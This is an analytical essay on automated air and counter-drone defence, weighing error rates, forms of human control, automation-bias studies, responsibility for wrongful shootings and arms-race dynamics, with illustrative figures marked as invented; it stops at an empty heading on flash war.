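A mistake usually does far more harm beside an airport than far out at sea. As a rough illustration, suppose that one mistaken target in ten near an airport is an airliner carrying 150 people, and the others carry nobody. Each mistake then kills 15 people on average, assuming that the weapon hits. Suppose also that each mistake at sea kills 0.02 people on average, and that both places face one raid every ten days. In each raid, automatic fire stops 15 drones instead of the 11 that a gun stops under raid-level approval. If each drone that gets through would kill two people, stopping four more drones saves eight lives per raid.

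| Use of automatic fire | Expected deaths from mistakes in ten days | Lives saved in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea, always on | 0.1 | 8 |
| Base beside an airport, always on | 75 | 8 |
| Base beside an airport, on for ten minutes around the raid | 0.05 | 8 |

All three rows use 500 tracks a day and an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why an admiral and an airbase commander could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. They also suggest that the time a defence spends in automatic mode can matter as much as the quality of its software. The third row is optimistic, because it depends on enough warning to switch on automatic fire before the drones arrive, and because debris and friendly interceptors could make mistakes more common during a raid.

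Being at sea does not in itself prevent mistakes. The Vincennes was in the Gulf, where civil air routes covered at least half of the navigable waters and at least 1,775 airline flights passed through one regional control centre in a week. The Department of Defense investigators noted that the Navy's tools for identifying aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach a target farther away and sooner than its sensors could evaluate it.

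A weapon's range also limits how much harm it can do. The missiles hit Flight 655 about 15 kilometres from the ship. A gun that reaches two kilometres covers less than a fiftieth of the area within 15 kilometres, so many fewer aircraft that pose no threat come within its reach. But even a short-range gun may have airliners in range if it is near a runway. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, includes the case of the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. A mistake like that can also cause a crisis between governments.

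### Missed shots and falling debris

Even when a defence chooses the right target, shots that miss can hurt people on the ground. A three-second burst at 4,500 rounds a minute is 225 bullets, most of which will miss a small drone. At sea they fall into the water. Land-based versions of the Phalanx use rounds that explode in the air before they reach the ground, which reduces the danger but still scatters fragments. The Gettysburg's second missile exploded harmlessly in the sea, but over a city it might have killed people.

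A drone that the defenders hit also falls, sometimes with its warhead intact. If a Shahed is flying at 50 metres a second at a height of 1,000 metres when its engine stops, it will take about 14 seconds to fall and could travel another 700 metres, ignoring air resistance. A base beside a city may therefore save its own aircraft but cause the drone to fall on people living nearby. Engineers can program a gun not to fire in certain directions, but an attacker who learns of this can send drones in over the city. The base must then either fire over the city or let the drones through.

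### The cost of not firing

People who want more automation can reply that people also die when a defence fails to fire. An inquiry limited to wrongful shootings leaves out those deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, and Fogarty lists the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired a year later. At Tower 22 in 2024, three soldiers died after their crew failed to recognise a drone that the radar had detected.

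Patriot crews in 2003 also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. A slower procedure might have saved the Tornado and the F/A-18 but let a missile through to a crowded camp. Hawley criticises the Patriot but accepts that a saturation attack could overwhelm operators who try to control each engagement. He warns that crews can trust automation too little as well as too much, and hold it back when the situation calls for speed.

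People also make serious mistakes without an automatic mode. The crew of the Vincennes got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. But if a program replaces the crew's judgement, someone must still decide which aircraft it may fire at, often months before anyone knows what will be in the sky. The engineers who wrote the Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles also made a human error, and it applied to every aircraft the battery tracked.

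The third premise is therefore plausible for a short-range weapon that protects a ship or a remote base during an attack, in airspace that commanders have cleared. An automatic defence that stays on all day beside a working airport would need an error rate far below 0.1 per cent, and its owners would have to measure that rate on real traffic before connecting the gun.

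## Can a person keep control when decisions take seconds?

If software still misidentifies some of what it detects, somebody has to limit the harm. Commanders have options besides having a person approve every shot or letting a weapon fire by itself, and they can combine them. Officials often present those two as the only choices.

### Four forms of control

The table lists forms of control by how much a person must do during an attack, from most to least.

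| Form of control | What the person decides | What they know at that moment | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | Whether to engage this object | Its track, its classification and perhaps a camera picture | The shot, by doing nothing |
| Raid-level approval | Whether this group of objects is an attack | The number, direction and apparent type, but little about any one object | The remaining shots, by ordering a ceasefire |
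| Supervision with a veto | Whether to interrupt the weapon | Whatever they have had time to check | Any shot they recognise as a mistake before the weapon fires |
| Limits set beforehand | Where, when, at what kinds of object and with which effector the weapon may fire | The usual air traffic and any intelligence, but not what will actually appear | Everything, until the weapon is on; after that, nothing unless someone is also watching |

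Whether a person can stop a weapon after firing it depends on the type of weapon. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and can call off an interceptor drone if it still has a radio link. Nobody can call back a bullet, and a microwave pulse ends before anyone could react.

Per-target approval and a veto both let an officer prevent any single shot, but while the officer is still deciding, the gun waits under per-target approval and fires under a veto. Suppose again that the gun needs 3 seconds for each object and the officer needs 10 seconds to judge one. In 45 seconds the gun can engage 15 objects. The officer can judge four of them before the gun turns to them, provided they pick objects far enough down the queue. Under a veto, the gun fires at the other 11 without anyone having judged them. Under per-target approval, the officer would also judge four, but the gun would let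 the other 11 through.

Raid-level approval can cover either a list of tracks or a description, such as anything flying low and slowly from the north. A description also covers objects that appear after the approval, which saves time but makes the approval more like a limit set in advance.

Armed forces have used such limits for decades. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Tom Watts gives the example of the Phalanx guns on British ships. On land, a commander could set the limits, and an officer could approve the response to each raid within them and keep a veto while the guns fire.

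### The Dutch test

In late September 2026 a fast drone launched from a disused Dutch airbase intercepted a mock enemy target. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes the test, and LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026) credits the account to the news agency Reuters. Nexus, a program made by the Amsterdam company Intelic, combined data from other companies' radars, sensors and cameras and identified the object as an attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that it was an enemy drone. A person made the final decision to launch the interceptor, which used AI to reach its target. Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous.

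The operator approved each target, but software had processed nearly everything they knew about it. If they saw the reconnaissance drone's picture, they could judge for themselves whether the program had interpreted it correctly. If they saw only the program's result, they could do little more than check that it matched a second program's, and fog might cause errors in both.

Intelic's staff describe two delays. Anika Kempter, a senior engineer, said that replacing human communication with autonomous systems saves minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. In Ukraine, people still sometimes pass on decisions by phone or chat app. The second delay is the commander's own decision. Korthals Altes said there are sometimes only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a jet-powered drone. Software can remove the phone calls while keeping human approval, as it did in the test.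 At 150 metres a second, such a drone covers 27 kilometres during three minutes of phone calls and 1.5 kilometres while an officer takes 10 seconds to decide. Most of the benefit may therefore come from connecting the equipment.

Faster targets could still weaken the commander's approval by leaving less time and less evidence for the decision. A reconnaissance drone has to get close enough to take a useful picture, and a jet may have passed before it can. The reported test involved one mock target, and Intelic, which has a €30 million contract with the Dutch Defence Ministry, has an interest in presenting the test favourably.

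Fiducial, a company in Delft, makes interception software that it says uses no AI. Its chief executive, Andreas Verbruggen, said of the human operator, "It's not necessary, but we choose to include the operator for now", according to IO+'s *Fiducial brings frontline-tested autonomy to counter-drone fight* (2025). In some tests, he said, the pilot had to take over because the interceptor would otherwise have hit the target drone. The override worked, but the pilot knew in advance that a collision would be a mistake, which an operator in a real attack would have to work out.

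Fiducial aimed to deploy more than 20,000 autonomous interceptors a month with Ukrainian partners from early 2026. If each launch needed approval, operators would have to approve more than 600 a day. Both companies say their systems could already work without that step, so they or their customers could stop requiring it.

### What makes control meaningful?

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments have discussed it at the United Nations since then but have not agreed on what it requires. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Watts and Ingvild Bode divide such control into three elements: the technology, the conditions in which people use it, and the interaction between operator and machine during a particular attack. They consider the interaction decisive.

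They argue that that interaction counts as control only if the operator knows how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understands the situation outside, and can question the system's choices as well as abort the attack.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that engineers had usually automated the work in small steps. Each step might look reasonable, but together they changed the operator's job from running the system to watching it. In automatic mode, five of the 11 short-range weapons reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can think about a target and stop the attack in that time. One Indian system needs a person only to abort an interception, according to people involved in its design.

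They also think this practice sets a standard for other weapons. If dozens of armed forces treat a few seconds of supervision as normal, diplomats may later accept it as sufficient without debating it. That is plausible, but a catalogue of weapons cannot show what diplomats were thinking.

The six-second figure describes how quickly a weapon can fire, not how long its crew has to think. Against a fast missile, a gun with a two-kilometre range has to fire almost as quickly as it can. A Shahed travels only 300 metres in six seconds. If the crew sees it 10 kilometres away, they have 160 seconds to examine it before it comes within the gun's range. The crew can therefore have real control over whether to fire at a single slow drone, even if the gun reacts in six seconds. Bode and Watts's criticism is much stronger for a missile, a surprise attack or dozens of drones at once.

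Their evidence has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and call the catalogue indicative rather than definite. Crews may rarely use a weapon's automatic mode, and the rules on when they can fire are often secret. The cases they describe in detail are all failures, including those involving three airliners and the aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003. These cases show how supervision fails but not how often it works, because mistakes that operators prevent seldom lead to public inquiries.

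The frigate Sides received the same radar data as the Vincennes on the day the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but the captain of the Sides did not authorise an attack because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The Sides did not have the automated Aegis system, but it was also not fighting gunboats as the Vincennes was, so the comparison does not show that Aegis caused the mistake. It does suggest that four minutes can be enough for an officer who understands what is going on to judge correctly.

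Bode and Watts also point to how Aegis labelled aircraft. The system changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 to match the number used on the Sides, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain of the Vincennes did not know the airliner's number had changed. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft that was descending, which may help explain why the crew believed the airliner was descending. A person with full authority over a launch can still get information about the wrong aircraft.

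### Hawley's account of supervision

Much of Bode and Watts's analysis of the Patriot comes from Hawley, the Army psychologist. He says that automatic mode gives operators few "decision leverage points", meaning moments when they can influence what the system does next. They have to stay alert through long periods when the machine is right, then recognise the rare occasion when it is wrong. He has described the operator, at worst, as a "warm body" at a control station.

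That job requires more expertise than pressing a button to approve a target. The operator must know both how an air battle normally develops and how the software is likely to misread it. But between 1991 and 2003 the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. The officer who decided to fire at the British Tornado in 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

Hawley knows one system very well, but its crews may not be typical. His argument should still worry anyone who plans to automate a defence and save on staff. An automated defence may need fewer operators on an ordinary day, but they need better training to notice when it goes wrong.

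### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes, though in much simpler conditions than a battle. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

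People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after a suggestion from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust machines too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, participants who changed their answers may have been wise to do so. On average, participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two options, and the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. The result is better evidence of who listens to machines than of who would let them make a fatal mistake.

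*What is Human in Judgment?*, a study by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, compared mistakes on the same task by 236 West Point cadets, tested in 2025, and 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the others did so in 9 per cent.

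Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. These figures are more useful for air defence because they estimate how often a person accepts the software's mistakes. The cadets' figure is close to the earlier assumption that an officer catches nine mistakes in ten.

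The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. If so, officers might often refuse to fire at real drones, but the figure is probably much too high. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of all rounds, so they would have received advice in roughly 520 of the easier ones. The comparison contains 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the cadet had already given the right answer before the AI suggested it. The study's method would count these cadets as rejecting correct advice, even though they had no reason to change their answer.

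Air-defence crews also face a harder task than the cadets did. Each cadet chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, while a crew usually sees the computer's label first and has to resist it if it is wrong. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, far more often than real systems are. The study cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. More accurate software could therefore make crews less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

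*What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that the experiment could not test whether people step in without being asked, which a veto requires them to do. Fear of blame may make them less likely to step in, because people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Under a veto, letting the gun fire is inaction, while stopping it is an action that could let a drone through, so an unsure officer might let it fire. If the officer had to approve each target instead, the same tendency would favour holding fire.

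Some evidence suggests that training can help. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in training. The young people from the general survey made almost no distinction. West Point may have taught the cadets to ask how well a system has been tested. But the cadets also knew more about AI to begin with and took the test three years later, so the study cannot isolate the effect of their training.

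### Earlier control or a late formality?

Some people argue that control has moved from the moment of firing to the design, testing and activation of the weapon, and that this control is no worse. Engineers and commanders can spend months deciding which objects a gun may fire at. Before anybody is in danger, they can run the software on recorded traffic, consult lawyers and correct mistakes, none of which an officer can do in 10 seconds. Similarly, people don't usually say that an artillery crew lacks control just because nobody can stop a shell in flight, since the crew decides where and when to fire.

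The comparison with artillery works best when little time passes between the decision and the shot. A gun crew knows roughly what is at the target when it fires, but a commander who switches on an automatic defence for a week cannot know what will fly past days later. Bode and Watts therefore treat the time a system runs without human intervention as a separate concern. Limiting that time to ten minutes keeps the commander's knowledge fairly current.

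Designers also have to decide how tightly to limit the speeds and angles that define a target. If the limits are too tight, a missile that flies slightly slower than expected will get through, but limits that are too loose will fit friendly aircraft, as the Patriot's did. Testing can help designers find a compromise, but someone has to repeat the tests after each software update, or the results will apply only to the old version.

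Critics reply that the person at the controls has become a formality, there mainly to take the blame. When air defences shoot down an airliner, the inquiry tends to emphasise human error. Bode and Watts argue that this diverts attention from the system's design and leaves operators at the bottom of the chain of command responsible for failures they could not have prevented. Iran blamed human error after its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. It is unclear whether the missile system was in manual or automatic mode, although the claim that its crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests manual. If so, a person decided to fire, but may have had poor information and training.

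This criticism is more convincing about vetoes than about approvals. If a confused operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval for each target will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will. A quick look can also help when the mistake is obvious. Thales, which makes the French Crotale air-defence system, says an infrared camera lets the operator see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, whereas radar shows only that something is flying. Recognising an airliner in a clear picture may take two seconds, but deciding whether a small drone is hostile may take much longer, and a picture may not be enough to tell.

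If approval is a formality, removing it does not give anyone more control. Either people must exercise control earlier, as the first view recommends, or they should not use the weapon in that way. Bode and Watts want international law to treat their conditions for meaningful control as hard limits. Strict limits could forbid a ship's crew from using automatic fire against missiles when they have six seconds to respond, and few captains would accept that. Bode and Watts say that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has treated the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as unproblematic.

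Both sides think that someone who approves a target in a few seconds cannot keep control alone. If so, that person should not bear all the responsibility either. It would be fairer to divide it according to what each person could foresee and prevent. An operator who ignores a clear picture of an airliner is responsible for that. If the screen never showed the airliner, the engineers who designed the display and the officials who accepted it bear more of the responsibility. A commander is responsible for choosing automatic mode, and for leaving it on after the reason for it has passed.

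### A base beside a town

Suppose a town with a hospital lies along the eastern fence of a base. Twenty drones approach from the north at night, flying at 40 metres a second. The crew notices them 4 kilometres away, which gives it 95 seconds. At that moment the hospital's rescue helicopter takes off, and three of the drones turn to approach over the town.

The commander has set limits in advance. The gun may not fire east, because stray rounds and wreckage would fall on houses in the town. It may fire only at objects flying at 30 to 50 metres a second, so that it ignores birds and aircraft. The first limit also protects the helicopter as long as it stays over the town, but it prevents the gun from stopping the three drones coming from the east. The commander could make that choice calmly, with a map and perhaps the mayor's advice, and an officer could hardly make a better one during the attack.

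The second limit has a flaw. A helicopter that cruises at 65 metres a second has to accelerate through the range of speeds at which the gun may fire. If it gains 2 metres a second every second, it spends 10 seconds in that range. If it is outside the eastern sector during that time, the gun may fire at it. Engineers might have found this by running the software on recordings of the helicopter's earlier flights, but only if the recordings included take-offs.

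A veto offers limited protection against that mistake. If the helicopter is one of 21 identical symbols on the screen and the officer checks them in no particular order, the officer has less than a one in three chance of checking it before the gun fires at it. If the display highlights any object that did not arrive with the group, the officer will probably check the helicopter first. The value of the veto depends heavily on how a software designer set up the display long beforehand.

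Per-target approval protects the helicopter best, because the gun cannot fire at it until the officer has considered it. But considering each target takes so long that the officer has time for only about half of the drones, and some of the rest may hit the town and harm residents.

With raid-level approval, the officer can confirm in 10 seconds that the twenty objects from the north are one attack and approve those twenty tracks, which do not include the helicopter. The officer can then spend the remaining 85 seconds on what the commander could not foresee, such as where the helicopter is heading and whether an interceptor drone could catch the three attackers before they reach the houses. This works only if the software keeps the tracks apart. If the helicopter flies through the group and the software swaps its track with a drone's, the helicopter becomes an approved target.

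In this attack, the first view is right about everything that people could know beforehand, such as where the houses are and where the gun may point. It does not deal well with the helicopter, because nobody knew until that minute that it would take off. The critics are right that checking 21 symbols while the gun fires would be mostly a formality. Their objection is much weaker against a single decision about the whole raid, because the officer has enough time and roughly the right information to make it.

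If the drones appeared only 600 metres away, the officer could not approve a shot in time. The commander would have to decide beforehand whether to let the gun fire by itself next to a town or accept that most surprise attacks would get through. If the gun then hit the helicopter, an inquiry might ask why the officer on watch did not stop it, even though the officer would have had only a few seconds to notice the mistake and the commander had weeks to ask the hospital for its flight paths.

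## Does defending with AI feed an arms race?

A defence that works this year may face a different attack next year, because the enemy will have seen it work. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore consider the rivalry between states as well as the drones over a single base. They worry that better defences provoke larger attacks, that a rival cannot tell defensive drones from offensive ones, and that armies in a hurry skip tests. They also fear that autonomous weapons on both sides could escalate a clash before any leader can stop it.

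### Better defences and bigger attacks

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, devised the best-known simple model of an arms race. It has two equations, one for each side:

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

Richardson had whole military budgets in mind, but the equations also fit a contest between drones and air defences:

- x is the attacker's yearly spending on drones, and y is the defender's yearly spending on stopping them;
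- k and l are how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending;
- a and b are how strongly the burden of its own spending holds each side back;
- g and h are what each side would add anyway, because of ambition or an old grievance.

If k and l are positive, spending levels off when ab is greater than kl, because restraint then outweighs reaction. When kl is greater, spending keeps growing.

Suppose each side starts at $20 million, g and h are $10 million, and a and b are 0.5. If k and l are 0.3, ab is 0.25 and kl is only 0.09. In the first year each side adds 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 + 10 = $6 million. If k and l are 0.6, kl is 0.36, and each side adds $12 million. Repeating the calculation once a year gives:

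| Year | Each side's spending, weak reaction (0.3) | Each side's spending, strong reaction (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 | $26 million | $32 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $93 million |
| 10 | $47 million | $211 million |
| 20 | $50 million | $707 million |

People who favour stronger defences reply that a good defence makes attacking pointless. In Richardson's equations, that would make k negative, because the attacker would spend less as the defender spent more. If k is −0.3 and l stays at 0.3, the attacker's spending settles at about $6 million and the defender's at about $24 million, so the defender still has to pay but there is no race.

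Ukraine's experience gives this reply little support so far. Ukraine raised its interception rate for long-range drones from 81 per cent in December 2025 to 89 per cent in April 2026, yet Russia launched 28 per cent more of them in April. Russia may have planned the increase long before, so the figures don't prove that better defence provoked it. But they do suggest that stopping nine drones in ten is not enough to make an attacker give up. A simple formula helps to explain why:

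attacker's cost for each drone that gets through = price of a drone ÷ (1 − interception rate)

If drones cost $35,000 each, and ignoring decoys, an attacker spends about $184,000 for each drone that gets through at an interception rate of 81 per cent, $318,000 at 89 per cent and $3.5 million at 99 per cent. An attacker may consider $318,000 a fair price for hitting a fuel depot. At $3.5 million it might stop sending drones, but it might also switch to ballistic missiles, which Ukraine finds much harder to stop.

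Attackers can also respond by making their drones smarter. Jamming in Ukraine encouraged both armies to use terminal guidance and probably led Russia to build a drone that navigates by camera. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) relates the growth of cheap drones to the "Red Queen effect", a term from biology for the need of species to keep adapting just to hold their place. He expects drone production to accelerate.

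But jamming is not an autonomous weapon. An attacker reacts to its losses whether or not an officer approved each shot. If the defender uses software to identify drones, the attacker has an added reason to redesign them to fool it, but that is a weak reason to choose a worse defence, especially for a country already under attack.

### Do larger numbers favour the attacker?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides keep adding drones in the same proportion, the balance often shifts towards the attacker first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

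They begin with a ground invasion. In one version of their model, the attacker can strike at ten points along a front. No more than one unit of troops fits at any point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With equal armies, the formula gives:

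| Size of each army | Troops that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.8 |
| 2 units | 1.2 |
| 3 units | 1.2 |
| 4 units | 0.8 |
| 5 units | 0 |

In this example, the defender divides its forces evenly among ten points, and each defending unit can stop two attacking units. If each side has one unit, the attacker can send its whole unit to one point, where it faces a tenth of a unit, loses two-tenths and gets the rest through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to stop one full attacking unit at any of them.

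Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A full defence at any one point must stop nearly everything there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, but fail if it fails at every point.

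Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and can get in each other's way. A standard model gives the expected number of hits on a ship as:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that one interceptor stops its target, and Q the chance that an unstopped missile hits the ship. If P is 0.7, Q is 1, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, ten missiles produce 0.9 hits on average and a hundred produce 9. The same share gets through, but the ship may survive one hit and not nine, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides grow in proportion.

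Drones used for defence might do better. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that they could hover near a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace around the target. They call it "plausible but far from certain" that drone defence will eventually follow the pattern they describe. They also acknowledge that their result matters less if guns or weapons that cover an area do most of the defending.

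Interceptor drones that ram their targets can each destroy only one attacker, so for now the missile formula describes them better than the hopeful version does. If that remains true, matched growth in numbers will keep favouring attackers. A reusable interceptor or a microwave weapon that stops many drones with one pulse could change this. Better software could also help by coordinating more interceptors than people could direct, and this gain in coordination could remain even if an officer had to approve the response to each raid.

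Predictions of this kind have a poor record. Garfinkel and Dafoe recall in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that researchers have mostly assumed, without testing the idea, that new technologies make attacking easier.

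### When a shield looks like a sword

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. If they respond by arming, everyone may end up poorer and no more secure. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Jervis thought the dilemma was worse when attacking was easier than defending. It should also be worse when a rival cannot tell whether a weapon is for attack or defence.

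By that standard, counter-drone weapons differ widely. A fixed gun with a two-kilometre range threatens nobody across a border 50 kilometres away, and neither do shelters or nets. But an interceptor drone can attack a truck if it is given a new warhead and new targeting software, and software that assigns interceptors to incoming drones can also assign attack drones to fuel tanks. *Swords and Shields* argues that armies can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so autonomy's effect on the balance between offence and defence depends on which uses turn out to matter most.

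*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) mentions reports that Russia was alarmed when Americans suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence. A drone that can get close enough to a launch site to shoot down a rising missile can probably also attack the site.

Even a purely defensive weapon can help an attacker. If guns protect an airbase, the bombers on it are safer and can keep flying, so a rival might object to the guns even though they never fire beyond the fence. But the commander of a well-defended base also has less to fear from a surprise attack, and so has less reason to strike first. For short-range defences, this second effect seems more important, because what the bombers can do depends on many things besides the guns.

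Letting a gun fire without approval adds little to the dilemma, because the gun has the same range and looks the same from outside as one that needs an officer's approval. The dilemma is much stronger for mobile interceptors and swarm software, even if a person approves every launch.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The largest new institution for autonomous weapons combines attack and defence. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West, who directed the Pentagon's innovation unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

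*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan of 30 November. The Pentagon wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027 and intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems that provide "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". The mission's wording doesn't mention defending bases.

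The president can create the command himself but must notify Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. The Senate would have to confirm the commander. Hegseth also wants special powers over budgets and purchasing, which may need a new law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

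The case for autonomous defence supports only part of this. Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as Military Times reported. He was talking about the months the Pentagon takes to buy a drone, not the time an officer has to stop one. Faster purchasing would be useful even if a person approved every shot.

The US Army's list of autonomous systems to field faster by fiscal year 2028 includes fires (artillery, rockets and similar weapons), combat vehicles, supply boats, equipment for breaching obstacles, and reconnaissance. It doesn't mention air defence by name. The office that oversees uncrewed weapons has also taken over the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Sharing engineers and software makes sense, but a rival looking at the organisation could not easily tell defensive work from offensive work.

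### Programmes in Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Both were already at war, so they could justify the change without predicting future swarms. In autumn 2026 a former Ukrainian defence minister launched an initiative called "Army of Robots", according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. These organisations are evidence of how important drones have become, but not of how many drones choose their own targets.

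China's programme is harder to judge, because the public evidence on its swarms comes mainly from exhibitions and tests. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

Each side's expectations about the other can drive a rivalry even if neither knows what the other has built. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things "that go faster than human reaction time". He added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to trust machines. If Chinese officials reason the same way about the United States, both countries could remove human control because each expects the other to do so.

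### Pressure to field weapons early

An army that fears falling behind may send a weapon to its troops before testing it properly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern. In April 2000, that pattern caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so ending an arms race would not put an end to rushed testing.

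According to Lawfare, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins" and that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". That could be right for a defence against an attack expected next month, but it is much less convincing for a weapon that will stand beside an airport for ten years.

Project Agincourt plans to test weapons in competitions, exercises and, where possible, combat. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promised that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Realistic tests are better than a manufacturer's demonstration. They are good at showing whether drones get through, because that happens often and everyone sees it, but less good at showing how often a weapon fires at something harmless, especially if the test range has no airliners or rescue helicopters.

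A statistical rule of thumb shows how much testing is needed. If software makes no mistakes on n harmless objects, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3 ÷ n, provided the objects are typical of later traffic. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, engineers need about 3,000 objects, or six days of traffic at a base that sees 500 a day. To show that the software would make no more than one mistake in ten years at that base, they need almost 5.5 million, or 30 years of traffic.

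A hundred bases could record in less than four months what one base would record in 30 years. Testing new software on those recordings would reduce the conflict between speed and safety, although it could still miss rare faults. The recordings become more valuable in a long contest with an adapting enemy, because engineers may have to retrain the classifier every few weeks and check it each time.

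### Is it really an arms race?

Scharre denies that countries are in an AI arms race. He relies on a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, under which an arms race involves abnormally fast growth in military spending because of rivalry between comparable powers. Military budgets historically grow 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 to 25 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of a competition to adopt the technology.

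He is right that AI has not caused anything like the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. But spending can be a small share of the budget and still be growing quickly. A rise from 0.7 to 1 per cent of the same budget would be an increase of more than 40 per cent, although two rough estimates can't establish that this happened. AI is also a general technology, and much of the money goes to things other than weapons. Counting drones and interceptors would be a better test, at least for the contest described here.

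Scharre objects mainly to the name "arms race" and thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better. He warns that armies can cut corners because they believe they are in a race. He also sees a risk of an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other. Two armies could each automate more to react faster, but gain no advantage and have less control.

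### The fear of a flash war

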